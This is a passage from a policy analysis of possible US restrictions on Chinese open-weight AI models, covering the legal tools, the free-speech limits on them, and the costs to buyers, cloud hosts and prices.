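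The December 2025 measure was part of the annual defence authorisation act, which sets Pentagon policy. The act also bars defence contractors from using DeepSeek's AI in their work for the department. The newest measure, the Commerce Department's chip rule, applies to Chinese developers, not to American users of their models. It stops Chinese AI firms from accessing advanced American chips over the internet, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

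Other governments have mostly restricted DeepSeek's own service or its use on official computers. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. Taiwan, Australia and South Korea limited it on government systems in February. In June a Berlin regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores. The Czech government barred state bodies from using DeepSeek's products in July, but its cyber agency exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. None of these measures stops a private firm from using downloaded weights.

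### Bills and the House recommendations

Proposals in Congress range from removing one app to barring Chinese AI from entering the country. A Senate bill, S. 765, would require executive agencies to remove the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service provided by its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill's wording fits a chatbot or an API much better than a file of weights on an agency's own server, so the DHS order already goes further than the bill. The No Adversarial AI Act, from June 2025, would have the government list AI made in countries it considers adversaries and bar agencies from using it.

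Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest bill in January 2025. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, with criminal penalties, and could make it an offence to download Qwen. Congress has not passed it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that a more recent, much softer bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

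The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China sorts its 12 recommendations into five groups, and its findings show what problem each group addresses.

- "Build the American Alternative" responds to a finding that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones at the price and performance buyers want.
- "Know What Is Running" responds to the difficulty of tracing models that companies adapt, rename and build into other products.
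- "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" addresses the growing hacking abilities of Chinese models. It takes up about five of the 11 pages of recommendations, the most of any group.
- "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" concerns distillation. The committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.
- "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies" looks beyond the present administration and the United States.

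The only outright prohibition known to be among the recommendations is a proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems. For private companies, the committees chose to warn against using the models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). It would also be awkward to tell companies to stop at once, given the finding that they lack an American substitute.

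### What officials have reportedly discussed

CNBC reported on 8 July 2026 that the US government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI (Cooper 2026, *The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, Engadget), but no restriction followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Rumours then spread that Washington would put the main open-weight developers on the Entity List, but it had not done so by mid-October (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

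In November the discussion turned to disclosure. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

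The plan would pressure companies even if it never took effect. Airbnb replied that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Representative Moolenaar welcomed the idea, saying that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

Beijing has objected to both the order and the disclosure plan. On 20 October Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said China opposes "overstretching" national security and politicising trade and technology, and promised to protect the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies, Chan reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated that promise almost word for word in November and added that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Neither statement named a countermeasure. China's draft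 controls on its own AI exports came out four days before DHS published the DeepSeek order. The two governments were also preparing for a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in mid-November, which gave both a reason to avoid escalation.

### Four targets for a restriction

A restriction could apply to a developer's own service in China, to an American host, to weights that a firm has downloaded, or to a derivative model under another name. Five kinds of legal tool are available, and their reach varies widely across these targets.

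| Legal tool | Chinese service | American host | Downloaded weights | Derivative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | Yes, for agencies and contract work | Yes, for agencies and contract work | Yes, for agencies and contract work | Yes, if the rule covers them and officials can trace them |
| Entity List | Only what Americans send to the developer | Only what the host sends to the developer | No | No |
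| Commerce's technology power (ICTS) | Yes | Yes | On paper, with serious legal doubt | On paper, with serious legal doubt |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes | If the host deals with the developer | Probably not | Probably not |
| Disclosure duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the firm knows the origin |

### Procurement rules

The government can refuse to buy almost anything, so procurement is its easiest tool. Congress created the Federal Acquisition Security Council in 2018 to judge whether a supplier endangers the government. The council reviews public and secret evidence and can recommend excluding the supplier. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for its own agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence services, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).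 An excluded supplier has little recourse.

Orders of this kind also prohibit contractors from supplying or using a barred product in performing a covered contract. The National Law Review noted that the first such order, against the data-protection company Acronis in 2025, left contractors unsure what counted as prohibited "use". The same doubt arises with DeepSeek. A contractor that writes an agency's software with a DeepSeek-based coding tool is almost certainly covered. One whose personnel office uses DeepSeek to sort job applications probably is not, but a cautious firm might remove the model everywhere to avoid having to prove that its use is allowed.

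The courts have so far favored the government. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain on a broad reading of the 2018 law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. DeepSeek is unlikely to overturn an exclusion when an American company could not. The case also gives American AI companies a reason to be wary of wider powers to exclude suppliers, since the government can use them against American companies too.

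Procurement rules can also change quickly. On 1 October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued an AI policy that officials can apply to new contracts before any formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government could add a clause against Chinese models the same way.

### The Entity List

The Entity List has little effect on Americans who use Chinese models, as Zhipu's case shows. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025, and Zhipu has since published several generations of GLM models that American companies run. Downloading a model sends nothing to Zhipu, so the list does not restrict downloads. An engineer who emails Zhipu unpublished code to fix a fault in GLM might need a licence, as might a firm that puts controlled military designs into a prompt on Zhipu's website.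 The list does not forbid ordinary payments to the company.

American export rules also don't cover published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Adding Moonshot or Alibaba to the list would therefore hurt them mainly by making it harder for them to buy chips and software. They might still lose customers, because some companies avoid all dealings with listed firms rather than pay lawyers to work out which are legal. A host negotiating a revenue share with Moonshot for Kimi K3 would probably reconsider.

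### Commerce's power over foreign technology

The Commerce Department has a much wider power over information and communications technology and services (ICTS). A May 2019 executive order lets it block transactions in this technology that pose an unacceptable risk and involve a supplier subject to the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which includes China. Under the rules, installing or using the technology counts as a transaction. This is the only existing power that could, in theory, make it illegal for a private American firm to run its own copy of Kimi.

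Commerce has used the power cautiously. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software and updates in the United States, but it did not penalise people who kept using existing copies. A similar order against DeepSeek's app and API would be straightforward, because a Chinese company provides the service and receives data from it. An order barring American hosts from offering the models would also be easy to police, because it would apply to a few large cloud companies and specialist hosts.

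Commerce's January 2025 rule against Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars is a closer precedent for open models because it exempts open-source software. The exemption requires the complete human-readable source code to be public, and open-weight releases often lack the training code. It also excludes open software that a company has modified for its own product and not shared, which fairly describes Cursor's Composer 2. If Commerce used the same wording in an AI rule, DeepSeek's weights might not qualify as open source, and Composer 2 would not.

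Enforcement against derivatives would be even harder because developers upload new derivatives of Qwen every day. A regulator that listed banned models by name would never catch up, so it would have to ban every model developed from a Chinese one and leave companies to find out whether the ban covered theirs.

### Emergency powers and the exemption for information

The ICTS rules and most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president freeze foreign property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets under the act, the company's API sales to Americans and its K3 agreements with cloud companies would have to stop. A separate 2023 law more closely fits Bessent's accusation about distillation because it authorises sanctions for serious theft of American trade secrets.

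Under an exception in the act, the president cannot use it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. The Treasury reads the exception narrowly, to cover works that already exist when a deal is made but not works made to order.

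On that reading, an answer that Moonshot's server generates for a paying customer gets no protection, but a weight file that anyone can download looks much more like a finished work. The government would argue that weights are a working tool rather than information, and that Congress had books, films and compact discs in mind. No court has settled the question for model weights. Commerce would face the same objection if it used the ICTS rules against downloaded copies.

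Sanctions could still make new releases harder to obtain. Hugging Face is an American company, and giving a sanctioned developer an account could count as providing a service to that developer. In 2019 the code-sharing site GitHub restricted accounts in several places under American sanctions. Alibaba could instead publish Qwen on its own site in China, but many American firms would hesitate to download it from there.

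The exception does not bind Congress, which can pass a law that does not rest on the 1977 act. In 2024 it passed one ordering TikTok's sale or closure, after the courts had stopped the executive branch from acting against the app.

### Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty is the only tool that could reach all four targets in the private sector without banning anything. It would also work unusually well for derivative models. Cursor knew that Composer 2 was based on Kimi and its customers did not, so a duty on Cursor would have revealed information that regulators could not have found themselves. The duty would be weaker further down the supply chain, because a company that buys a finished product may not know which models it uses. A workable rule would have to require each supplier to tell the next company in the chain.

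The administration would need legal authority for the plan. The Securities and Exchange Commission can require disclosures from listed companies, but that would miss start-ups. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, but failing to disclose a model's origin is not always deceptive. Congress could impose a general duty to disclose, and the Commerce Department could try to do so under its ICTS powers.

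The constitutional right to free speech limits what the government can make a company say about itself. Courts usually allow rules that require companies to tell customers plain, uncontroversial facts. In 2015, however, the D.C. Circuit confirmed its decision to strike down part of a rule that made manufacturers declare on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that might finance war in the Congo. The court objected to making companies condemn their own products. A required notice that "our support assistant uses Alibaba's Qwen" should therefore survive a court challenge, but one calling the assistant a national security risk might not.

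### Published weights and free speech

Opponents of a ban on published weights argue that it would restrict speech, because weights are a text that people publish, read, copy and study. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Foreign companies abroad have no constitutional rights in the United States, but Americans who read what they publish do. In a 1965 case that involved a copy of the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

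Defenders of a ban reply that people can learn something by reading source code, but nobody reads weights, which are trillions of numbers useful mainly because a computer can run them. Courts have allowed limits on code based on what it does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function.

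The government's reasons for a restriction would matter as much as the nature of the file. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it relied on the app's collection of Americans' data, a concern unrelated to what users said. That concern supports restricting DeepSeek's own service but not weights on an American server. If the government instead objected to Chinese censorship in the models' answers, it would be restricting speech because of its content, and courts almost always strike such laws down. Insecure code and weak resistance to hijacking would be safer grounds, but the government would then have to explain why it banned Chinese models with those faults and not other models with the same faults.

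A narrow rule would therefore be much more likely to survive in court than a broad one. Judges are especially hostile to orders that stop publication, such as one requiring Hugging Face to delete Qwen. A ban on Chinese models in power-station controls would instead regulate what operators do.

### The case for and against a restriction

The House committees argue for acting early mainly because a foreign technology becomes harder to remove once it has spread, as Congress found with Huawei. Supporters can add that Chinese developers answer to a government that can change the terms at any time, and that companies should not profit from selling models in America if they trained them by breaking American firms' terms of service. The remaining uncertainty about hidden behaviour in the models is another reason for caution.

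Opponents argue that a restriction would leave much of the danger unaddressed, since criminals would ignore it and hosting the models in the US already removes most of the data risk. They say it would burden honest companies and might also cover American developers who learned from Chinese models. They add that a ban would start a free-speech dispute the government could lose, and would leave buyers more dependent on a few closed suppliers.

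The case for banning the Chinese-run service is strongest, because a ban would stop a real flow of data and leave firms free to run the same weights elsewhere. A ban on Chinese models in sensitive systems is also easy to defend, since a hidden fault there could do serious harm and there are few such systems to check. The case for a general ban on the weights is weakest. Such a ban would mainly protect against planted behaviour, which nobody has publicly found in a major Chinese release, and it would also cover low-risk uses such as sorting email.

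Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. The title puts testing and standards before restriction. That order has a practical advantage, because a standard for resisting hijacked instructions or writing secure code would apply to models from any country and give the government evidence for a narrower ban later.

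### How likely each measure looks

The most likely step is a wider federal ban covering developers besides DeepSeek, with roughly an 80 percent chance by the end of 2027. The legal authority exists, the courts have accepted a broad reading of it, and the House committees recommend such a ban. The Alibaba model on a government website also gives agencies an embarrassing reason to act. The defence authorisation act, which Congress usually passes in December, is an obvious place for the ban because it carried the one on DeepSeek last year. More support for American open models is similarly likely. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans urged Trump in November to back low-cost American AI.

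There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that the US will add Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba to the Entity List over the same period. Three security agencies have formally accused all three companies of distillation, and a listing needs no new law. But the administration has had the same accusations to act on since the summer and has held back, and it has wanted to keep talks with Beijing on course.

The chance of a binding disclosure duty for private companies seems to be about one in three. It would cost little, fit the administration's dislike of regulation better than a ban would, and offend Beijing less than a ban. But it has no obvious legal basis for companies without listed shares, and Reuters found no sign that officials had settled on it. A duty limited to federal contractors is much more likely, because the government can write it into contracts.

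There is perhaps a one in four chance that the Commerce Department will ban Chinese-run AI services. It could follow the Kaspersky case, and most customers could switch to American hosting. But DeepSeek's service is small enough in the United States that officials may not think a ban is worth the dispute.

The chance that the US government freezes a Chinese developer's assets seems to be around one in ten, and lower for Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. A general ban on running downloaded weights has at most a one in twenty chance. It would probably need an act of Congress, would immediately be challenged on free-speech grounds, and would be nearly impossible to enforce against copies that firms already have. All of these odds would rise sharply if a backdoor were confirmed in a major Chinese model, or if investigators traced a destructive attack on American infrastructure to one.

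## What a restriction would change for buyers, clouds and American open-weight models

A rule that covered only government agencies would spare Airbnb, DoorDash and nearly every other American user of Chinese models, while a ban on all commercial use would force them to find replacements. The table compares four possible rules, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Who is affected | Government-only ban | Compulsory disclosure | Ban on US hosting | Ban on all commercial use |
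|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Agencies and contractors switch | Firms with public-facing products may switch | Large firms run their own copies, small ones switch | All firms switch, perhaps from derivatives too |
| Inference hosts | Small loss | Some customers leave | Lose their strongest models | Also lose customers' own versions of those models |
| Large clouds | Slightly more government work | May drop remaining Chinese models | Small loss, more machine rental | Lose that rental, sell more closed models |
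| Closed labs | Slightly more government work | Small gain | Gain small and medium-sized customers | Gain most, with fewer rivals |
| US open-weight developers | A new customer for offline models | Can advertise American origin | Hosts need their models | Most demand, but their own models may break the rule |

### How each rule would work

The House committees recommend a version of the first rule, Bot Mutiny reports. It would keep Chinese models out of government computers and anything a contractor does for an agency, with few exceptions. It would also keep them out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, which would affect some private companies. Civilian agencies already have to remove DeepSeek, so contractors would probably have more to change than the agencies. A contractor that sells the same software to the government and to private customers would have to maintain two versions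 or remove the Chinese model from both. Many would drop the model entirely, which would spread the ban beyond government work.

American open-weight developers would gain customers among government agencies that work on networks with no internet connection. These agencies cannot call a lab's service, so they can either download an open model or persuade a closed lab to install its model on government machines.

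Disclosure would work by embarrassing companies, so it would affect some products much more than others. Airbnb's guests might care that a Chinese model answers them, but DoorDash would probably lose few orders by disclosing on its website that its automated code reviewer uses one, because nobody outside the company sees that tool. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, disclosure would change little unless customers objected. But Anysphere was already considering moving away from Chinese models before any rule existed, so some firms need less pressure than he expects.

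A ban on US hosting would hit small firms hardest. A firm that now pays Baseten or Fireworks by the token would have to run the model itself. For a model as large as GLM-5.2, that makes financial sense only at high, steady volumes. DoorDash could probably manage it, but a ten-person start-up could not. Unless the government also banned buying directly from DeepSeek, the start-up could do that instead, but its prompts would go to China. A hosting ban on its own could therefore worsen the data problem officials mention most often.

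Officials would also have to decide what counts as hosting. If Amazon rents out a server and the customer loads Kimi onto it, Amazon may not know which model is running. Covering such rentals would require cloud providers to inspect what their customers run, but exempting them would let companies sell ready-made installations of such models on rented machines, which is effectively hosting.

A ban on all commercial use would close those routes. It would also cover products built on Chinese models, such as Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor is better placed than most companies because its new owner, SpaceX, trains the Grok models and could supply a replacement base model. A start-up that has spent its money adapting Qwen would have to start again from a weaker open model or pay a closed lab.

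### Replacing a model

DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to move off one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. It could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Switching time depends mainly on how much a firm has built around the model.

In the simplest case, an engineer switches models by changing the name and address in a settings file and rerunning the tests. A tool that summarises support calls may need little more than that. The work grows if the firm has tuned its prompts to one model, since another may format its answers or call tools differently and break the software that reads those answers. The firm also has to check the new model's speed and memory use, repeat the security review and, for anything customers see, run the two models side by side for a while.

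A model is harder to replace once a buyer has trained it further. Airbnb's adjustments to Qwen do not work on any other model, so the firm would have to repeat that training on the new one. It could reuse its training examples if it kept them. If a Chinese model wrote some of those examples, Airbnb would need to know whether the rule allowed their use.

Search systems have a similar problem. Many store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that software can find texts with related meanings. Embeddings from different models can't be compared with each other, so a firm that had to replace a Qwen embedding model would have to process its whole archive again.

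If four engineers at $25,000 a month each spend six months replacing a Chinese model, the labour costs $600,000. If the American substitute also costs $10,000 a month more to run, the extra running costs would take five years to reach that amount. For deeply embedded models, switching can therefore cost more than the higher price afterwards. A long transition period would reduce the expense, because firms replace their models every year or so anyway and could switch to an American one then.

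A firm also has to find every Chinese model it uses. A downloaded model usually comes with a configuration file that names its design, and its token vocabulary is often recognisable even if someone has renamed the model. A customer who uses a product through an API sees neither. Kimi's presence in Composer 2 became known only because a developer inspected Cursor's traffic. According to IANS, the House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. Such a list would make any later ban easier to comply with.

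The rule would still have to define which models related to Chinese ones it covers. A version of Qwen with extra training is clearly derived from a Chinese model. DeepSeek has also published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's answers, so those models have American weights that a Chinese company adjusted. A strict rule would cover the Qwen and Llama versions as well as Nvidia's Nemotron, while a loose one would cover only the Qwen version.

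### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee open their report by comparing Chinese AI with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later funded a programme to "rip and replace" it, providing $1.9 billion in 2020 and about $3.1 billion more in December 2024. Some of the comparison's premises are stronger than others.

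The chairmen's first premise is that American competitors cannot match Chinese prices. That was true of network equipment, since no American company made a full range of mobile radio equipment, and carriers that gave up Huawei usually turned to Ericsson or Nokia. In AI, American companies make the best models and sell some very cheap ones. The premise is much stronger for open-weight models alone, where the committees found no competitive American product.

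They also expect buyers to become dependent on the supplier. A carrier needs Huawei for spare parts, repairs and software updates, and a supplier that can update equipment can also tamper with it. Airbnb and DoorDash have no contract with the Chinese developers whose models they run, and nobody in China can change or switch off their copies. The Huawei comparison better fits firms that buy from DeepSeek's own service, although those firms are also the quickest to switch.

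The third premise is that removal takes years and costs billions. With telecom equipment, engineers had to climb towers and install new radios without cutting off rural customers, and taxpayers paid because small carriers could not. If five engineers took six months to replace an AI model, at a cost of $750,000, then $5 billion would pay for nearly 6,700 replacements. DoorDash, a heavy user, reported one replacement that took six months. The cost to the whole economy is unknown, but most of the affected firms could afford their own share.

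Firms also replace models much faster than carriers replace radios. A carrier may keep a radio for ten years or more, while a firm that chose DeepSeek R1 in early 2025 has probably replaced it already. Unless Chinese labs keep releasing new models, American firms' dependence on Chinese models will shrink even without a ban.

The chairmen have the stronger argument on tracing, because a carrier can list its towers but may not know which models its suppliers use. The hardest cases to fix would be small models built into machines, such as a controller in a factory or water plant with no internet connection, because replacing one could require a site visit, as with a radio. That supports the committees' proposal for critical infrastructure better than it supports a general ban.

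The chairmen also mention DJI, the Chinese drone maker, whose case suggests a milder restriction. In December 2025 the government restricted new foreign-made drone models and parts. A similar rule for AI could cover only models released after a certain date. Firms would keep their existing systems until they wanted better ones, which nearly all of them would within a year or two.

### What the clouds offer and what they would lose

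Amazon, Microsoft and Google all added Chinese models to their AI platforms in 2025. Microsoft listed DeepSeek R1 within days of its release, Amazon sold R1 as a managed service from March and added Qwen3 in September, and Google offered DeepSeek and Qwen models over the summer. They have been slower to add the strongest recent releases, and in July 2026 none offered the leading Chinese open-weight models on its main platform.

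Moonshot's licence explains part of that, since a large cloud company needs a separate agreement to sell Kimi K3. It does not explain the absence of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which any host can offer. The clouds may have decided that the political risk outweighed the income, because government agencies are among their largest customers.

Specialist hosts took the business instead. Fireworks ran GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 for Harvey's legal tests, Baseten and Cloudflare sell GLM-5.2, and Databricks offers Kimi models. A hosting ban would cost these companies far more than it would cost Amazon. Nearly all of Fireworks' traffic comes from models adapted using customers' own data. If many of those are built on Qwen or Kimi, a ban would deprive Fireworks of models that its customers cannot get elsewhere, which are the most profitable kind for a host.

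Hosts would keep their chips and could run American open models on them, but they would depend on American developers to release good ones. The start-up Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched its newest model, Inkling 2 Small, only on its own platform and promised to release the weights later. If American developers do the same with every release, hosts will always be selling older models than the developers themselves offer.

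The large clouds would probably gain from either of the broader bans. They sell closed models, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through them. If that share held in the third quarter, about $8 billion of Claude sales passed through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The clouds keep part of those sales or earn money from running the models. Google would gain most from customers who moved to Gemini, because it would keep all of the revenue. The clouds would lose some rental income from firms that run Chinese models on their machines, but advanced chips are scarce enough that other customers would take most of that capacity.

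### American and European open-weight models

According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the committees had reviewed. The chairmen had already accepted that Chinese models have advantages in a letter to DoorDash, which lists competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization among the reasons American firms choose them. The letter is quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

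The size of the gap depends on which Chinese model is compared. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a harder version of its Intelligence Index, and tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the old version, scored 46 on the new one, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Among models whose weights were public on 27 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for the highest score, 32.

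Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported on 5 November that Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the new index. That is almost level with the best DeepSeek model and 16 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score has since risen to 47. Thinking Machines charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens, while Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The difference in cost per task is proportionally smaller, at $1.18 compared with $3.68, because Inkling 2 Small writes about 150,000 output tokens per task.

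The overall score hides large differences between kinds of work. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's change, Inkling 2 Small and Kimi K3.1 Pro both score 25 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands, Inkling 2 Small scores 13 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 67 percent, the highest score of any model when the new index came out. A firm that uses Kimi to fix bugs might hardly notice a switch to Inkling, but a firm that uses it to run long jobs on a server certainly would.

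Thinking Machines plans to use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but has not set a date. When it does publish the weights, Inkling 2 Small will be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China on the early November ranking. The other Western models that Artificial Analysis had ranked with public weights therefore scored 31 or less. The main ones are:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, is more than a year old. In May it was about 11 points behind Kimi K2.6 on the index of Epoch AI.
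- Google's Gemma 4, from April 2026, has 31 billion parameters in the version Epoch AI lists, so a firm can run it on one or two chips.
- Nvidia's Nemotron and the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, come with training data. A buyer who worries about hidden behaviour can inspect far more of them than of any Chinese model.
- Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, has 675 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral launched it in December 2025 at $0.50 and $1.50 per million tokens.

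The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, released another competitor, K2-Horizon, in September under the Apache 2.0 licence. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, lists it at 37.8 on the old index, compared with 48.6 for GLM-5.3.

Any of these might do for Airbnb's kind of work. The lack of a strong American open model matters more to companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which train a base model further and sell the result. They need the best base model they can get, which is currently Kimi.

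Public funding for American alternatives has been small. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million for open models, and Nvidia added $77 million. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion this autumn, about 80 times that combined total. The House committees want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt.

An American substitute for Chinese open models would not have to match OpenAI. A December estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, reported in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing equal to about 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek, which would have the equivalent of 50,000 chips at most. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, including the server, matching DeepSeek's capacity would cost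 $2.5 billion, half the price of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Money and chips would not guarantee a good model, since Meta had plenty of both and still lost the lead in open models to China in 2025. But if the aim is to stop American firms choosing Chinese models, paying for a substitute would probably achieve more than a ban, and a ban without a substitute would mostly benefit the closed labs.

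### The effect on prices

In the pricing model set out earlier, the leader's best price rises by 50 cents for each dollar added to the quality gap between its model and the open alternative. A ban would widen that gap, because buyers would have to use a weaker open model.

In Epoch AI's May figures, GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 6.6 points and gpt-oss-120b by 17.4, so a ban on Chinese models would have made the gap between GPT-5.5 and its open-weight competition 2.6 times as large. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and 34 ahead of Inkling 2 Small, so a ban would make the gap 1.9 times as large. In the earlier example, the gap was worth $10 and the best price was $6.50. Making that gap 1.9 times as large raises the best price by roughly 70 percent, to about $11, and using May's 2.6 instead more than doubles it, to about $14.70.

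Those increases are far too high as forecasts, because they were calculated as if the leader had no closed rivals. In May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 1.6 points behind GPT-5.5, much closer than Kimi. The December rivals can be compared more exactly, because Artificial Analysis also measures cost per task. A buyer should pay at most the cost of the alternative plus the value of Fable 5.2's extra successes. The table shows that limit for tasks worth $20 and $200, using index scores as rough success rates.

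| Alternative to Fable 5.2 | Score | Cost per task | Limit on Fable's price, $20 task | Limit on Fable's price, $200 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed, US) | 57 | $1.01 | $2.61 | $17.01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, China) | 47 | $3.68 | $7.28 | $39.68 |
| Inkling 2 Small (weights promised, US) | 31 | $1.18 | $7.98 | $69.18 |

A ban on Kimi would raise the third-party open limit on Fable's price from about $40 to $69 on the expensive task. That would not affect what buyers pay while OpenAI sells Sol, which limits Fable to $17. Fable 5.1, the version on sale in October, cost $13.04 per task, close to Sol's limit and far below Kimi's. Kimi also has little effect on Sol's price. By the same calculation, Kimi would let OpenAI charge up to $5.68 on a $20 task, but Sol costs only $1.01.

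Other Chinese models do no better on these tasks. GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08 per task, according to Huxiu. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that MiniMax's M4 ties with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and costs $1.74 per task, but Artificial Analysis lists M4 as a closed model.

These costs are for hard tasks, with the models set to maximum effort. On easy work, where weaker models nearly always succeed, Chinese models still compete on price, and a ban might matter more. If every Chinese model disappeared, OpenAI could raise the price of its small GPT-6 Luna from $0.10 and $0.50 to $0.25 and $1.50 before it cost more than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did in the summer. At the token counts assumed earlier, Airbnb's conversations and summaries would then cost about $1,300 a day instead of $500. The increase of about $300,000 a year is half the cost of the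 six-month replacement project above. Competition from Meta's cheap Muse Ember would probably stop the price from rising that far.

Given the models available in December 2026, a ban on commercial use would probably raise flagship prices by a few percent at most. Prices for small models might rise by half, and a tripling seems to be the upper limit. A disclosure rule or a government-only ban would have almost no effect on prices, because most buyers could still threaten to switch to a Chinese model. A hosting ban would have an effect somewhere in between, since only firms large enough to run their own copies could still make that threat.

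A ban would last for years, though, while the gap between Chinese and American models changes within months. In July, Kimi K3 cost slightly less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol and was nearly as capable, so a ban then would have removed a close rival. Chinese developers could catch up again, and under a ban American buyers would not benefit. The OECD identified eight developers that had recently offered the best combination of quality and price, including Chinese ones. A ban would leave fewer sellers, who would find it easier to keep prices up. The current price war among American companies suggests that a ban would do little immediate damage, but the price war may end once those companies stop trying to impress new shareholders.

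### Firms outside the United States

An American rule would not stop a company in London or Singapore from using Kimi, but its American competitors would have to pay more for the same work or do without a model they could adapt. Chinese state media emphasize this disadvantage. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Chinese experts who say the investigation's approach would raise costs for American companies and consumers, and *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (李, 2026) argues that American start-ups are already paying for the DeepSeek ban. Both outlets have an interest in this argument, and the existing ban covers only government systems and contracts, so it can't have cost many start-ups much yet.

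A ban would put most firms at a small disadvantage, because AI is a small part of their costs. If a firm spends 2 percent of its revenue on AI and a ban raises that bill by a fifth, its costs rise by 0.4 percent of revenue. A company that sells a coding assistant may spend half its revenue on running models, and the same increase would take 10 percent of revenue, which could be its whole profit. Foreign makers of AI products would gain most, and some American start-ups might move their model hosting abroad. The government would need to specify whether a ban covered foreign subsidiaries and imported software that contains a Chinese model.

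American labs could also charge different prices in different countries. They would still compete with Chinese models abroad but not at home, so their most profitable price would be lower abroad. Anthropic already charges 10 percent more for requests that must stay on US servers, so its billing can distinguish between locations. Foreign customers could then pay less than Americans for Claude as well as for Kimi.

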